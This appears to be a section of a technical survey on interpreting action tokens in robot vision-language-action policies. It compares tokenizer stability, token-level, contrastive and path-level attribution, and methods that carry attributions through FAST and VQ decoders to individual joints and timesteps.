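| Starting window | Median segment after training | Gripper changes near a cut | Triples reused in another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 timesteps | 13 timesteps | 87% | 74% |
| 32 timesteps | 16 timesteps | 72% | 71% |
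| 64 timesteps | 38 timesteps | 26% | 61% |

All three versions moved towards shorter segments, and more rounds might have brought them closer together. After eight rounds, however, the units in the last version were about three times as long as those in the first, and only a quarter of gripper changes fell near a cut. Reuse was fairly high in all three despite these differences, so high reuse doesn't show that a tokenizer has found the one natural set of units.

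The CoBoVLA and Moto results are compatible. CoBoVLA's dictionary shows that people can read many of the codes within one trained tokenizer, and the Moto result shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same codes after retraining. I expect a retrained CoBoVLA codebook would have at least one code for descending with an open gripper, but not necessarily four, and not with the same limits.

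### Labelling codes by hand

Anyone who labels codes by hand should record which saved tokenizer the labels belong to and the numerical precision used to run it. CoBoVLA's codebook stays frozen while the planner and actor train, so a new planner doesn't change which movements the encoder assigns to each code. Training a new codebook invalidates the old labels, even with the same design and training data. This problem is specific to learned tokenizers. Fitting FAST twice to the same data should give the same vocabulary, because the cosine waves are fixed and the merges follow from counts.

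Labels for movements last longer than labels for code numbers, because retraining a tokenizer can change which movements a number stands for. If a few hundred segments are labeled "lift", "descend" or "grasp", one can encode them with the retrained tokenizer and check which codes they get. The "lift" label can move to a new code if nearly all the "lift" segments share it. If they are spread over five codes, the tokenizer no longer has a single code for lifting.

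The same set of segments gives two error rates for every label: the share of segments with the code that don't fit the name, and the share of movements fitting the name that don't have the code. Code 27 does well on the first and probably badly on the second. A label for a residual code has to include the level, and a label for a secondary code also needs the primary code it corrects.

Another option is to add a training objective that favors some vocabularies over others. SALT uses instructions for this, and *LexiconVLA* uses changes in the state of the scene. Jadhav used recordings from a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movement. The resulting tokenizer used 44 of its 128 codes on robot video, compared with 126 without the recordings. An added objective can therefore reshape a vocabulary, but Jadhav did only one training run for each target, so it is unknown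 whether the objective also makes separate runs agree in that case.

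## What does an attribution to a single output token explain?

One can compute a heat map for any number the policy outputs, so one can compute it for any action token, even if no one knows what the token means. The number is usually the log-probability of the token that the policy produced. For a compressed token, the map explains why the policy preferred that token to the rest of the vocabulary, given the prefix, but often not why the robot moved as it did.

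### What the score compares

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, set out the procedure for language models. They hold a stored response fixed, mask part of the prompt, and compare the response's score before and after masking:

F = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

ΔF = F(original prompt) − F(masked prompt)

Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the part of the response before position t, and the sum runs over the output tokens to be explained. For a robot policy, x is the camera image and the instruction, and a sum with one term gives the attribution for one action token. A positive ΔF means the masked part supported the token. Both runs use the same prefix, even if the policy would have generated a different one without the masked part.

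Probabilities sum to one, so a token's log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. If ℓ_v is the logit of vocabulary entry v and t is the chosen token, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇ log p_t = Σ p_v · ∇(ℓ_t − ℓ_v), over all v other than t

The ordinary score is therefore a weighted sum of comparisons between the chosen token and each alternative, and the likeliest alternatives count most.

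In the running example, suppose the policy has produced A and now gives B = (−4, −18) a probability of 0.6. Three alternatives share the other 0.4:

| Alternative to B | Probability | Share of the weight | Effect on the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 alone, with −18 to follow | 0.20 | 50% | none |
| (−5, −18) | 0.15 | 37.5% | the joint rises slightly more steeply |
| (−4, 18) | 0.05 | 12.5% | most of the gripper's switch reverses |

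In this example, half the weight goes to a difference in how the tokenizer splits the integers into tokens, and an eighth goes to the direction of the gripper's switch, which a viewer would probably most want explained. Ordinary FAST policies seem to give alternative splits much less probability, so the example is closer to a policy trained on random splits. Binning avoids this problem because every alternative token is another value for the same joint at the same timestep.

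### "Token 3" and the third moment

Even under binning, token numbers do not match timesteps. On a seven-joint robot, token 3 sets the third joint at the first timestep, and the third timestep begins with token 15. A figure that shows one heat map per token alongside the robot's movement would therefore be wrong if it placed the map for token 3 next to the third timestep. With binning, relabelling the maps corrects the figure.

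Relabelling doesn't work for FAST because its tokens don't correspond to a fixed timestep or joint. Token 3 in the example is C, which changes the gripper at all four timesteps. If the attribution map for C highlights the rim of a cup, the rim may have influenced how abruptly the gripper switches, but the map doesn't show what the robot was responding to at the third timestep.

Learned codes that each affect only a few timesteps are a partial exception. If each code covers four timesteps, as in VQActFlow, the attribution map for the third code applies roughly to timesteps 9 to 12 and their neighbours.

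### Evidence already spent on an earlier token

An attribution to one token can miss evidence that shaped the movement through an earlier token, as with the cup that made the arm start moving left. This is especially likely with residual codes. In the two-level example, P1 determines most of the movement and Q2 only corrects it. An attribution map for Q2 might give the cup almost no weight because the cup mainly influenced the choice of P1, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the robot had ignored the cup.

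*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The important evidence in one image was an officer's cap. Scoring only direct contributions to the answer ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the intermediate words raised it to 51st, and counting every path raised it to 2nd. The evidence had reached the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

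Their method puts the direct contribution of each token to each later token in a matrix W, scaled so that the largest entry is 1. It then adds up paths of every length:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

The factor γ sets the weight given to longer paths. Suppose γ = 1, the cup contributes 0.05 directly to Q2 and 0.8 to P1, and P1 contributes 1 to Q2. The cup's total contribution to Q2 is then 0.05 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.85, which is 17 times its direct score.

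*Tokengeist* (2026) reports a similar loss in long conversations between users and AI agents. One-step attribution gave a nonzero score to fewer than 20% of the turns that had supplied information from two steps back. Tracing each intermediate turn back through its own context kept that share above 50%.

Both studies concern language output, but the mechanism should also apply to action tokens, because the policies that generate them also condition each token on the earlier ones. Summing over paths can recover the cup's influence, but the result is only as good as the direct scores in W, which Yuan and colleagues derive from the model's attention layers.

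### Choices with no physical consequence

Two entries in a learned codebook may decode to almost the same movement. If the policy gives one a probability of 0.48 and the other 0.45, the comparison between them gets 87% of the weight in the gradient. The attribution map then mostly explains a choice that barely affects the robot's movement.

Token choices often seem to matter little. *CAP* (Chen et al.) tested one Robomimic policy that chose from 128 codes at each position. Even with the correct prefix, it picked the demonstration's next code only 40.7% of the time, yet it succeeded in 91.7% of episodes. Near-duplicate codes probably explain only part of this gap, because some of the other choices may have led to different movements that also worked.

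In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch between the policy's tokens and the demonstration's. In a benign mismatch, the policy predicts the tokens for a different action close to the demonstrated one. Any other wrong prediction is an uncontrolled mismatch, which may decode to a very different action. It is impossible to tell from the tokens alone which kind has occurred.

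*PoLAR* (2026) measures the distance between the code vectors of wrongly predicted tokens and the correct ones, and then the distance between the resulting ten-timestep movements. A similar check is useful before interpreting a heat map, where one can replace the chosen token with the second most likely one and decode both strings. If the movements are nearly identical, the map explains little more than why the model chose one of two labels for nearly the same movement.

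### Vivid maps for runs of zeros

FAST strings often contain tokens that stand only for zeros. A policy might give such a token a probability of 0.99 almost regardless of the image. If masking the whole image lowers this to 0.98, ΔF is only 0.01. For a token that determines a grasp, a fall from 0.6 to 0.03 would give a ΔF of 3.

Heat maps can hide this 300-fold difference because the software often divides each map by its own largest value. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scales its maps of language-model inputs this way. After scaling, the brightest region is equally bright in both maps, and the zeros appear to depend on the image as much as the grasp does. Printing ΔF next to each map or using one colour scale for all the maps avoids this mistake. Liang and colleagues' method suits a common scale because its scores add up to ΔF.

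A run of zeros can still reflect a real choice. In the example, a token with four zeros could have replaced C = (0, 0, 0, 8), and the gripper would then have ramped gradually instead of switching suddenly. Why a policy chose the zeros over C is a sensible question about the gripper, but the ordinary score mixes that comparison with comparisons to the rest of the vocabulary.

### Comparing a token with a named alternative

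A contrastive score asks why the model chose token t instead of one particular alternative f, called the foil. The quantity to explain is the difference between their logits:

F = ℓ_t − ℓ_f = log p_t − log p_f

The two forms are equal because the sum that normalizes the probabilities cancels out. All other alternatives drop out of the comparison.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapts three standard attribution methods to this difference. In one example, the language model GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution maps usually highlight the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. The contrastive maps show that "dog" supports "barking" over the foil "crying", and that "stop" supports it over the foil "walking".

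Yin and Neubig tested the method on 12 grammatical patterns where a known word determines the correct form. Contrastive maps generally matched that word better than ordinary maps, which didn't always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the word and the prediction. This is promising for robots, where the nearest input is usually another action token and the evidence of interest is further back, in the image or the instruction.

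For B, a natural foil is (−4, 18). Comparing B with this foil removes the alternative split and the change in the joint's slope, leaving only the question of why the gripper switches one way rather than the other.

A good foil is hard to find. Tan and colleagues compared the wrong token in real language-model failures with a correct one, the foil, and required that substituting the foil put the model back on a correct course. They found suitable pairs for only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark. When they had a pair, the input map alone revealed a pattern behind most failures on three benchmarks, but many failures in mathematics remained unexplained.

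They also placed each comparison at the earliest token where the output went wrong. This helps because later tokens can be predicted partly from earlier ones, without the original input. If a leftward and a rightward reach start with the same token and differ at the second, the comparison belongs at the second, because a later token's prefix would already contain the direction.

A foil for a FAST token must contain the same number of integers as the token it replaces, or every later value will move to a different place in the table. It should also decode to a movement that differs in the way being studied, and the policy should give it a realistic probability. Sometimes no single token meets these requirements. B has no suitable single-token foil if the vocabulary lacks an entry for (−4, 18), because the policy then has to write the reversed switch as two tokens, −4 followed by 18.

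Contrastive scores are therefore most useful for clear-cut choices, such as opening or closing the gripper, and for learned codes with fixed positions. They help less when a small change in a joint's path is spread over several tokens. Even with a well-chosen foil, linking the evidence to a joint or timestep requires carrying the attribution through the decoder.

### Codes without their geometry

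In an ordinary policy, the contrast between two similar codes need not be small, because the policy receives the codes as bare labels. Chen and colleagues note in *CAP* that standard training penalizes every wrong token equally, whether its code is close to the right one or far from it. The classifier can therefore separate near-duplicate codes using image features that have little to do with the movement.

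They found that the classifiers separated tokens along far more directions than the codebooks varied in. Across eight tokenizers, the codebooks had average ranks (numbers of independent directions) of 3.2 to 12.4, while the ordinary classifiers had ranks of 79.7 to 111.3. Most of the directions in which a classifier separated tokens therefore had no counterpart among the codes.

In Codebook-Aligned Prediction (CAP), which favours codes near the policy's output vector u, the logit of code k is −τ‖u − V_k‖², where V_k is the code's vector and τ is a positive scale. Expanding the squares gives the contrast between a chosen code and a foil:

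ℓ_t − ℓ_f = 2τ u · (V_t − V_f) + a constant

With the codebook and scale fixed, the image affects this difference only through u. As two codes get closer together, V_t − V_f shrinks, and so does the gradient. The attribution map for a choice between near-duplicate codes is therefore close to zero everywhere unless someone rescales it.

Chen and colleagues designed CAP to make robots succeed more often and did not test it for attribution. But their experiments show that the geometry carries information about actions. When they shuffled the pairing of code vectors and tokens, average success on Robomimic fell by 64 to 70 percentage points. They also forced policies to choose wrong tokens. For six of the eight tokenizers, the wrong tokens chosen with CAP decoded to movements closer to the correct one than those from an ordinary classifier.

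Distance between codes is still an imperfect guide to distance between movements because the decoder is nonlinear. CAP also has no direct equivalent for FAST, whose tokens have no code vectors.

### Averaging over tokens, or scoring the path

One method in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Token Activation Map, computes a map for every generated action token and averages the maps instead of choosing a single token. The gradient method described earlier also averages over the output tokens. Averaging can capture a decision that is spread over several tokens, but it doesn't show which part of the output an image region influenced. Token Activation Map located objects such as stairs and doors fairly well, but its maps for "move forward" were diffuse.

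The models in that study choose among moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping, so their outputs are easy to interpret. With FAST, an average over tokens would give a run of zeros the same weight as a token that determines a grasp. The average would also depend on how the policy splits the same values into tokens. In the sequence A B C, B would get a third of the weight, but its values would get half if the policy wrote them as two separate tokens, −4 and −18.

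The study's perturbation method explains the path instead, by measuring how far perturbations move the robot's predicted positions and headings from the original ones. The study compared this with the gradient method at 200 decision points where people had marked the relevant image regions. With the path score, 48% to 66% of the top-scoring 1% of pixels lay in the marked regions, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 52% with the gradient method. For the top half of pixels, the two methods were within three percentage points of each other.

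This is limited evidence for explaining paths instead of tokens. The two methods also test the input differently, since one blurs regions and the other follows gradients. Agreement with human annotations doesn't prove that a map is faithful either, because a model may rely on things that people consider irrelevant.

### Steering by words instead of action tokens

The feed-forward part of each transformer layer in the policy adds up fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) listed the tokens that each vector favours most. Action tokens appeared in these lists in every layer of π0-FAST and OpenVLA, and were most common in the last layer.

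Häon and colleagues steered the policy with groups of vectors that favour words with related meanings, such as "slow" or "fast", rather than with vectors that favour a particular action token. They set the weights of a group to a fixed value while the policy ran. A list of numbered FAST tokens does not indicate a direction or speed, and they classed one such list as non-semantic.

In simulation with OpenVLA, the "fast" groups produced hand movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" groups. On a real arm with π0-FAST, the "low" group produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" group produced the smallest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" groups had little effect compared with the unmodified policy. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already have treated its normal movement as high and fast.

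This approach doesn't require knowing what any action token means, and it gives results as physical quantities, such as the height of the hand. But it doesn't show which action tokens changed the movement, or how. Grouping by word meaning can also combine different behaviours, such as moving slowly to be careful and moving slowly because the robot is stuck.

### Token probability as a sign of success

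Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, use token probabilities to choose between movements. In their method, TokenPB, a separate module generates 16 candidate chunks as continuous commands. A version of FAST converts each candidate into tokens, and the vision-language model scores the string by its average log-probability:

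score = (1/L) · Σ log p(c_l | s, c_<l)

Here L is the number of tokens in the string, c_l is token l and s is the observation. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score.

Scoring whole strings avoids reading meaning into any one token. Since the encoder tokenizes every candidate, alternative splits don't affect the comparison. But the average log-probability per token depends on length. A string with a total log-probability of −2 scores −0.5 if it has four tokens and −0.25 if it has eight, so extra tokens that are easy to predict can raise the score.

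Choosing among 16 candidates instead of using just one raised average success by 2.7 percentage points in simulation and 17.1 on real robots. Successful episodes also had higher scores than failed ones in all four groups of LIBERO tasks. That correlation may partly reflect task difficulty, because the groups with lower success rates also had lower average scores. The selection results are stronger evidence because all the candidates in each comparison respond to the same observation.

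TokenPB doesn't identify the part of the image or the movement that made a candidate score well. Its probabilities also measure how common a movement is in the demonstrations, and the theory behind the method assumes that more common movements tend to be better. If most demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left, an equally good path on the right would get a lower score.

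## Can an attribution be carried through the decoder to timesteps and joints?

Explaining why joint d received its command at timestep t takes two calculations. The first divides the decoded command among the tokens, which for FAST is exact and needs only addition. The second measures how much each part of the image or instruction influenced the command. This is harder because the policy picks discrete tokens, which blocks the gradient, and the ways around this need many samples or many runs of the policy.

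No published method appears to carry an attribution through the decoder to timesteps and joints for FAST or VQ tokens. The closest work on FAST, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), changes the action tokens of π0-FAST instead of explaining them. The projection described here is derived from standard results and has not yet been tested in robot experiments.

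### Dividing a FAST command among its tokens

Each FAST token adds a curve to the decoded movement, so its contribution to one joint at one timestep is the height of its curve there. In the running example, the joint's command at the last timestep is 0.56, of which token A contributes 0.30, B 0.26 and C nothing. Large contributions can also nearly cancel. At the first timestep, A again contributes 0.30 but B contributes −0.26, so the command is only 0.04.

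Percentages would be misleading here because, at the first timestep, A's share of the command would be 773% and B's −673%. Signed amounts in command units avoid this problem.

The division also depends on which feature of the movement needs explaining:

| Quantity for the joint | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command at the first timestep | 0.30 | −0.26 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Command at the last timestep | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.56 |
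| Change from first to last | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Sum over the chunk | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

If the commands are absolute joint positions, the third row gives the distance the joint travels, and B accounts for all of it. If they are small displacements, the fourth row gives the net movement, and A accounts for all of it.

These amounts compare the chunk with one whose coefficients are all zero. Removing a token here means setting its integers to zero, because deleting it would shift every later value. The zero chunk holds each joint at the midpoint of its normal range, which may be an odd reference for a robot controlled by positions. If the reference were a resting pose of 0.30 instead, A would contribute nothing.

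Once the reference is fixed, several popular attribution methods give the same answer for a linear map. These include integrated gradients and Shapley values, both explained below. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) points out that with a zero reference, this answer is the value times its weight.

Like the DCT, principal component analysis (PCA) rebuilds a movement as an exact sum of fixed curves, but it learns those curves from the data. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) compared tokenizers based on the DCT, PCA and an autoencoder (a learned encoder and decoder). The autoencoder reconstructed movements most accurately but did not control the robot best, and the DCT beat PCA by 3.0 percentage points on tasks seen in training. A decoder with exact contributions therefore doesn't have to reduce performance.

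### Dividing a movement among learned codes

With a nonlinear decoder, the outputs from decoding each token alone do not generally add up to the output from decoding them together. In the residual VQ example with the tanh(u + v) decoder, P1 = (1, 0) and Q2 = (0, 0.5) alone give 0.762 and 0.462, which add up to 1.224, but together they give 0.905.

The quickest approximation uses the decoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every decoded command with respect to every number in the code vectors. Multiplying each code vector by the matching derivatives estimates its contribution. In the example the derivative is 0.181, which gives P1 0.181 and Q2 0.090. These add up to only 0.271 of the 0.905, because tanh is nearly flat at that point. The Jacobian also describes very small changes to a code vector, but a policy can only switch from one code to another.

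Integrated gradients (IG) corrects for this by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a reference, or baseline, to the actual codes. For code i with vector e_i and baseline vector b_i,

IG_i = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂e_i dα, with the derivative taken at b + α(e − b)

The contributions always add up to f(e) − f(b), a property called completeness.

Shapley values switch whole codes instead. Starting from the baseline, one inserts the actual codes one at a time and records how much each changes the command. A code's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of insertion. These values also add up to the full difference. The results for the example are:

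| Method | Baseline | P1 | Q2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian times code vector | none | 0.181 | 0.090 | 0.271 |
| Integrated gradients | zero vectors | 0.603 | 0.302 | 0.905 |
| Shapley values | zero vectors | 0.602 | 0.303 | 0.905 |
| Integrated gradients | P3 and Q4 | 1.207 | 0.603 | 1.810 |
| Shapley values | P3 and Q4 | 1.367 | 0.443 | 1.810 |

The two methods give nearly the same contributions when the baseline is zero vectors. When the baseline is another pair of codes, P3 and Q4, their contributions for Q2 differ by more than a third. Both results satisfy completeness, so neither is wrong, but a contribution is hard to interpret unless its method and baseline are given.

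A neutral baseline is hard to find. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token that its model learned to treat as missing information. It notes that autoregressive language models have no equivalent, and that zero vectors and padding tokens are unfamiliar to them. Action decoders generally have the same problem, because they are trained on sums of codebook entries and may never see a zero vector.

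It seems better to use the codes of a real movement as the baseline, such as staying still or reaching the other way. The contributions then add up to the difference between two movements that the robot could make. But IG runs the decoder on vectors between codes, and Shapley values run it on mixtures of codes from the two movements that the encoder may never have produced. The decoder's output may be unreliable in both cases.

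Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for short strings. A chunk with eight codes, as in QueST, has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of actual and baseline codes. For each combination, a single decoder pass outputs the value of every joint at every timestep, without running the policy.

### Why the gradient stops at the token choice

This leaves open how to connect the command to the image. If a policy picks the likeliest token at each position, a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves the tokens and the decoded command the same, so the command's derivative with respect to that pixel is zero. At a few points, the change makes the policy pick a different token, and the command jumps.

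Averaging over the strings the policy might generate removes the jumps, because token probabilities vary smoothly with the image. Under binning, this average is easy to compute for one token, since each bin has a fixed value. But a compressed command depends on the whole string, and there are far too many possible strings to list.

An identity called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, makes it possible to estimate the gradient from samples. Let y(T) be the command for joint d at timestep t when the policy generates the string T. The expected command is

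J(o) = Σ p(T | o) · y(T), over all strings T

Once T is fixed, y(T) does not depend on the image, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

∇J = Σ y(T) · ∇p(T | o)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, or ∇p = p · ∇log p. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ p(T | o) · y(T) · ∇log p(T | o) = E[y(T) · ∇log p(T | o)]

The last form is an average over strings, so one can estimate it by sampling strings from the policy, decoding each one, multiplying its command by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the products. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, derives the identity for the parameters of a probability distribution. Here the pixels take the place of those parameters.

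For example, suppose the first token turns the arm's base left or right, and the second moves the wrist in the same direction as the base, with a command of −0.5 for left or 0.5 for right. The brightness x of one pixel sets the probability of turning right to 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.5 at x = 0. At that point, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the rightward string and −0.5 for the leftward one. The identity gives 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5 × −0.5) = 0.25, so raising the pixel's brightness by 0.1 raises the expected wrist command by about 0.025.

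The calculation doesn't differentiate the decoder, so it works for FAST, plain VQ and residual VQ. It is also unaffected by choices that have no physical consequences. Two strings that split the same FAST coefficients differently have the same y, so shifting probability from one to the other leaves J unchanged. If the decoder also receives the observation, as in Wall-OSS-0.5, the derivation needs one more term, the average of ∇y.

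The closest precedent is *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same identity to find which internal components of a language model affect the outcome of a long chain of reasoning. The outcome is a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the length of the reasoning. The method averages the gradient with respect to the model's internal activations along a path from a baseline activation to the actual one, as in IG. Replacing the correctness score with a decoded joint command would turn this into an attribution for a robot.

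### What the estimate costs

The estimator is correct on average, but single samples can be very noisy. Suppose the wrist commands in the example were 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and −0.5. The true gradient would be 0.025, but each sample would give either 0.30 or −0.25. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient would take about 12,100 samples.

Most of that noise comes from the part of the command that both strings share. Because the average of ∇log p is zero, subtracting any constant from y leaves the expected result unchanged. Subtracting the mean command of 0.55 makes every sample in this example equal 0.025, so one sample would be enough. A real policy makes dozens of uncertain choices per chunk, and each adds noise that a single constant can't remove.

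*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this noise in training a language model to choose its own token boundaries. With one sample per sequence, the plain estimator was too noisy for efficient learning, so the method needed noise reduction. An attribution for a single camera image can use more samples, but halving the error takes four times as many. Pertsch and colleagues measured 750 milliseconds per chunk for FAST. At that speed, generating 1,000 samples one after another would take 12.5 minutes, before computing any gradients. Generating them in parallel would take less time.

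The same samples can be used for every joint and timestep. For a chunk of 50 timesteps and 7 joints, one gradient per sampled string is enough to build all 350 maps, because the same gradient can be multiplied by each of the 350 commands.

The first of two further complications is that the expected command can differ greatly from the one the robot executes. *ELMO* (2026), for instance, tests a FAST policy with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. If a policy turned left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45, greedy decoding would always produce a wrist command of −0.5, while the expected command would be −0.05. The gradient then shows what shifts the odds between the two turns, but it can't fully explain the size of the executed movement.

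Invalid FAST strings also complicate attribution. In *SHAPE* (2026), FAST tokens encoded chunks of 64 timesteps by 55 dimensions, and 15% of the robot test windows failed to decode. A decoder that returns the midpoint for these failures gives them a y of zero. A pixel can then receive a high score because it makes invalid strings more likely, even if it doesn't affect the direction of movement. Excluding the failures, or preventing them with constrained decoding, avoids this, but the formula must then use probabilities over the restricted set of strings.

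### Why weighting the token maps is only a heuristic

There is a tempting shortcut that uses only the string the policy actually produced. One computes an ordinary gradient map for each token's log-probability, multiplies it by that token's contribution c_i to the chosen joint and timestep, and adds the results:

shortcut = Σ c_i · ∇log p(T_i | T_<i, o)

For the joint's last command in the running example, this would be 0.30 times A's map plus 0.26 times B's. These weights are generally wrong, even though the result looks like an explanation of the 0.56.

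In FAST, the choice of token i affects its own contribution and, through the prefix, the contributions of all later tokens. It can't affect the earlier ones. If every string decodes, the score-function identity becomes

∇J = E[Σ w_i · ∇log p(T_i | T_<i, o)], where w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + … + c_N

The earlier contributions drop out because ∇log p averages to zero at every position once the prefix is fixed. The correct weight for a token's map is therefore its own contribution plus those of all later tokens.

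In the wrist example, the shortcut gives a blank map, although the true gradient is 0.25. The first token turns only the base, so its contribution to the wrist is zero and the shortcut discards its map. The second token is certain once the first is known, so its gradient is zero.

Correcting the weights doesn't fully fix the method, because a single string is still only one noisy sample. Suppose every string the policy might generate gives the joint a command of 0.56. No pixel then affects the command, but multiplying 0.56 by the gradient of one string's log-probability still produces a map. Averaging over many strings cancels it.

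### Moving attributions between time and frequency

Vielhaben and colleagues address a related problem in time series. A single point in a recording of sound or a heartbeat means little to a person, so they move attributions from timesteps to frequencies. They insert a virtual inspection layer before a trained network. The layer transforms the signal into frequencies and back, which leaves the network's output unchanged but lets an attribution method explain that output in terms of frequencies.

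They mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and preserves its total at each layer. If timestep t has value x_t and relevance R_t, and frequency k adds C_k · w_k(t) to x_t, that frequency receives

R_k = C_k · Σ w_k(t) · R_t / x_t, over all timesteps

The transform must be linear and invertible. The relevance of each timestep must also be its value times some factor, R_t = x_t · c_t, because otherwise dividing R_t by x_t can produce very large scores where the signal is close to zero. In practice, Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

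In a test of the method on artificial signals whose important frequencies were known, LRP, IG and gradient-times-input each placed 94% of their positive relevance on those frequencies, compared with 51% for the plain gradient. With more noise, the figures were 80% and 46%.

In another test, they trained a classifier on spoken digits after adding noise only to recordings of "zero". The classifier then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zeros, whatever the digit. The problem was only slightly visible in a map of relevance over time, in the silences before and after the word. It was clear in the frequency map, where the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz.

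Cross-domain integrated gradients generalizes the idea to other transforms. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, apply IG to the transformed signal z and differentiate through the inverse transform. For real-valued transforms, component i receives

(z_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(z)) / ∂z_i dα

Here f is the network, T⁻¹ is the inverse transform, b is the transformed baseline, and the integral again follows the straight path between the baseline and the signal. Completeness holds if the transform is invertible and both it and its inverse are differentiable.

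In a test with a heart-rate model, deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, while deleting the top 3% of timesteps changed it by 10. This comparison somewhat favors the frequency map, because a pulse concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, so 3% of the frequencies hold much more of the signal than 3% of the timesteps. A test with a seizure detector was fairer because it compared components within one domain. Deleting the highest-ranked component changed the predicted probability by 0.177, while deleting a random one changed it by 0.008.

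FAST's cosine transform meets these conditions, but its rounding step doesn't, because many movements round to the same integers and rounding has no useful derivative. Learned tokenizers also map many movements to the same codes. Kechris and colleagues exclude non-invertible and approximately invertible representations from their guarantees.

Both methods also transform a network's input, whereas FAST applies its transform to the policy's output. This makes the remaining step easier and removes the division by x_t. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so for each joint

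∇E[x_t] = Σ s_k · cos(π(2t + 1)k / 2H) · ∇E[C_k], over all waves k

One estimates a signed heat map for each of the joint's coefficients, then applies the inverse DCT to the maps, pixel by pixel. Suppose brightening a pixel by one unit raises the expected coefficient of the constant wave by 0.02 and lowers that of the slowest wave by 0.02. Over four timesteps, the resulting effects on the joint are −0.003, 0.005, 0.015 and 0.023. The pixel affects the end of the movement much more than the start, even though both coefficients span the whole chunk.

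The coefficient maps have to keep their signs until the last step of the calculation. If the software takes absolute values earlier, as many heat-map displays do, effects that should cancel at the first timestep add up instead.

Vielhaben and colleagues warn that transforming each channel separately can't reveal interactions between channels. Similarly, the projection shows that a pixel affects two joints at the same timestep, but not whether the policy coordinates them.

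### Comparing decoded movements directly

Perturbing the input avoids the need for token probabilities. One blurs part of the image, has the policy generate a new token string, decodes it, and subtracts the original movement from the new one. The result is a signed change for every joint at every timestep. Because the policy regenerates the whole string, the change includes the effect of evidence that influenced later tokens through earlier ones, such as a cup that made the arm start moving left.

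*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) uses this approach to find irrelevant objects that disturb a policy. It blurs distracting objects or adds noise to the background, then measures a weighted distance between the resulting action chunk and several chunks sampled from the original image. If the policy samples its tokens, two chunks from the same image will also differ, so a blurred region's score is meaningful only if it exceeds the distance between those chunks.

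Blurring one region at a time can miss an object when another provides the same information. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead blurs random sets of regions. A region's score is the average squared difference between the new and original actions over the sets that included it. The paper's experiments indicate that policies generalize less well when more of their important regions are in the background.

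Zhang and colleagues justify the squared difference by assuming that a policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution of fixed width around a mean. That assumption doesn't suit a token policy choosing between a leftward and a rightward reach. The squared difference still measures how far the movement changed, but not how far the policy's probabilities changed. Squaring and summing the differences also hides the direction, joint and timestep of the change. Keeping the signed difference for each cell of the chunk would preserve all three without additional runs.

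A perturbation can also make FAST's output undecodable, and decoding errors are more common in unfamiliar situations. In the running example, an all-zero fallback would change the joint's last command from 0.56 to 0. The blurred region would then appear to control the joint, even though blurring it had only produced a malformed string. Counting failed strings separately from changed movements avoids this mistake.

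### Gradients of continuous actions

Policies that output continuous commands have no discrete choice to block the gradient. *STAR*'s action-gradient maps use π0.5, a successor to π0 that generates such commands. *STAR* first averages the predicted actions over the chunk:

u = (1/K) · Σ a_k, over the K actions in the chunk

It then projects u onto its own direction and takes the image gradient. The averaging removes the distinction between timesteps, and the projection merges the joints into one number.

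This method would miss the gripper completely if applied to the decoded commands in the running example. The joint's average is 0.30, but the gripper's average is zero because its values before and after the switch cancel. The vector u therefore points entirely along the joint, and the map explains only the joint's average level. To explain the gripper's command at the third timestep, one would differentiate that command alone.

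The maps do serve their original purpose of checking a steering method. *STAR* carries updates from earlier layers into the last third of the network, more strongly when the robot's recent motion has been steady. This raised the share of the gradient that fell on the task-relevant object in all five test sets.

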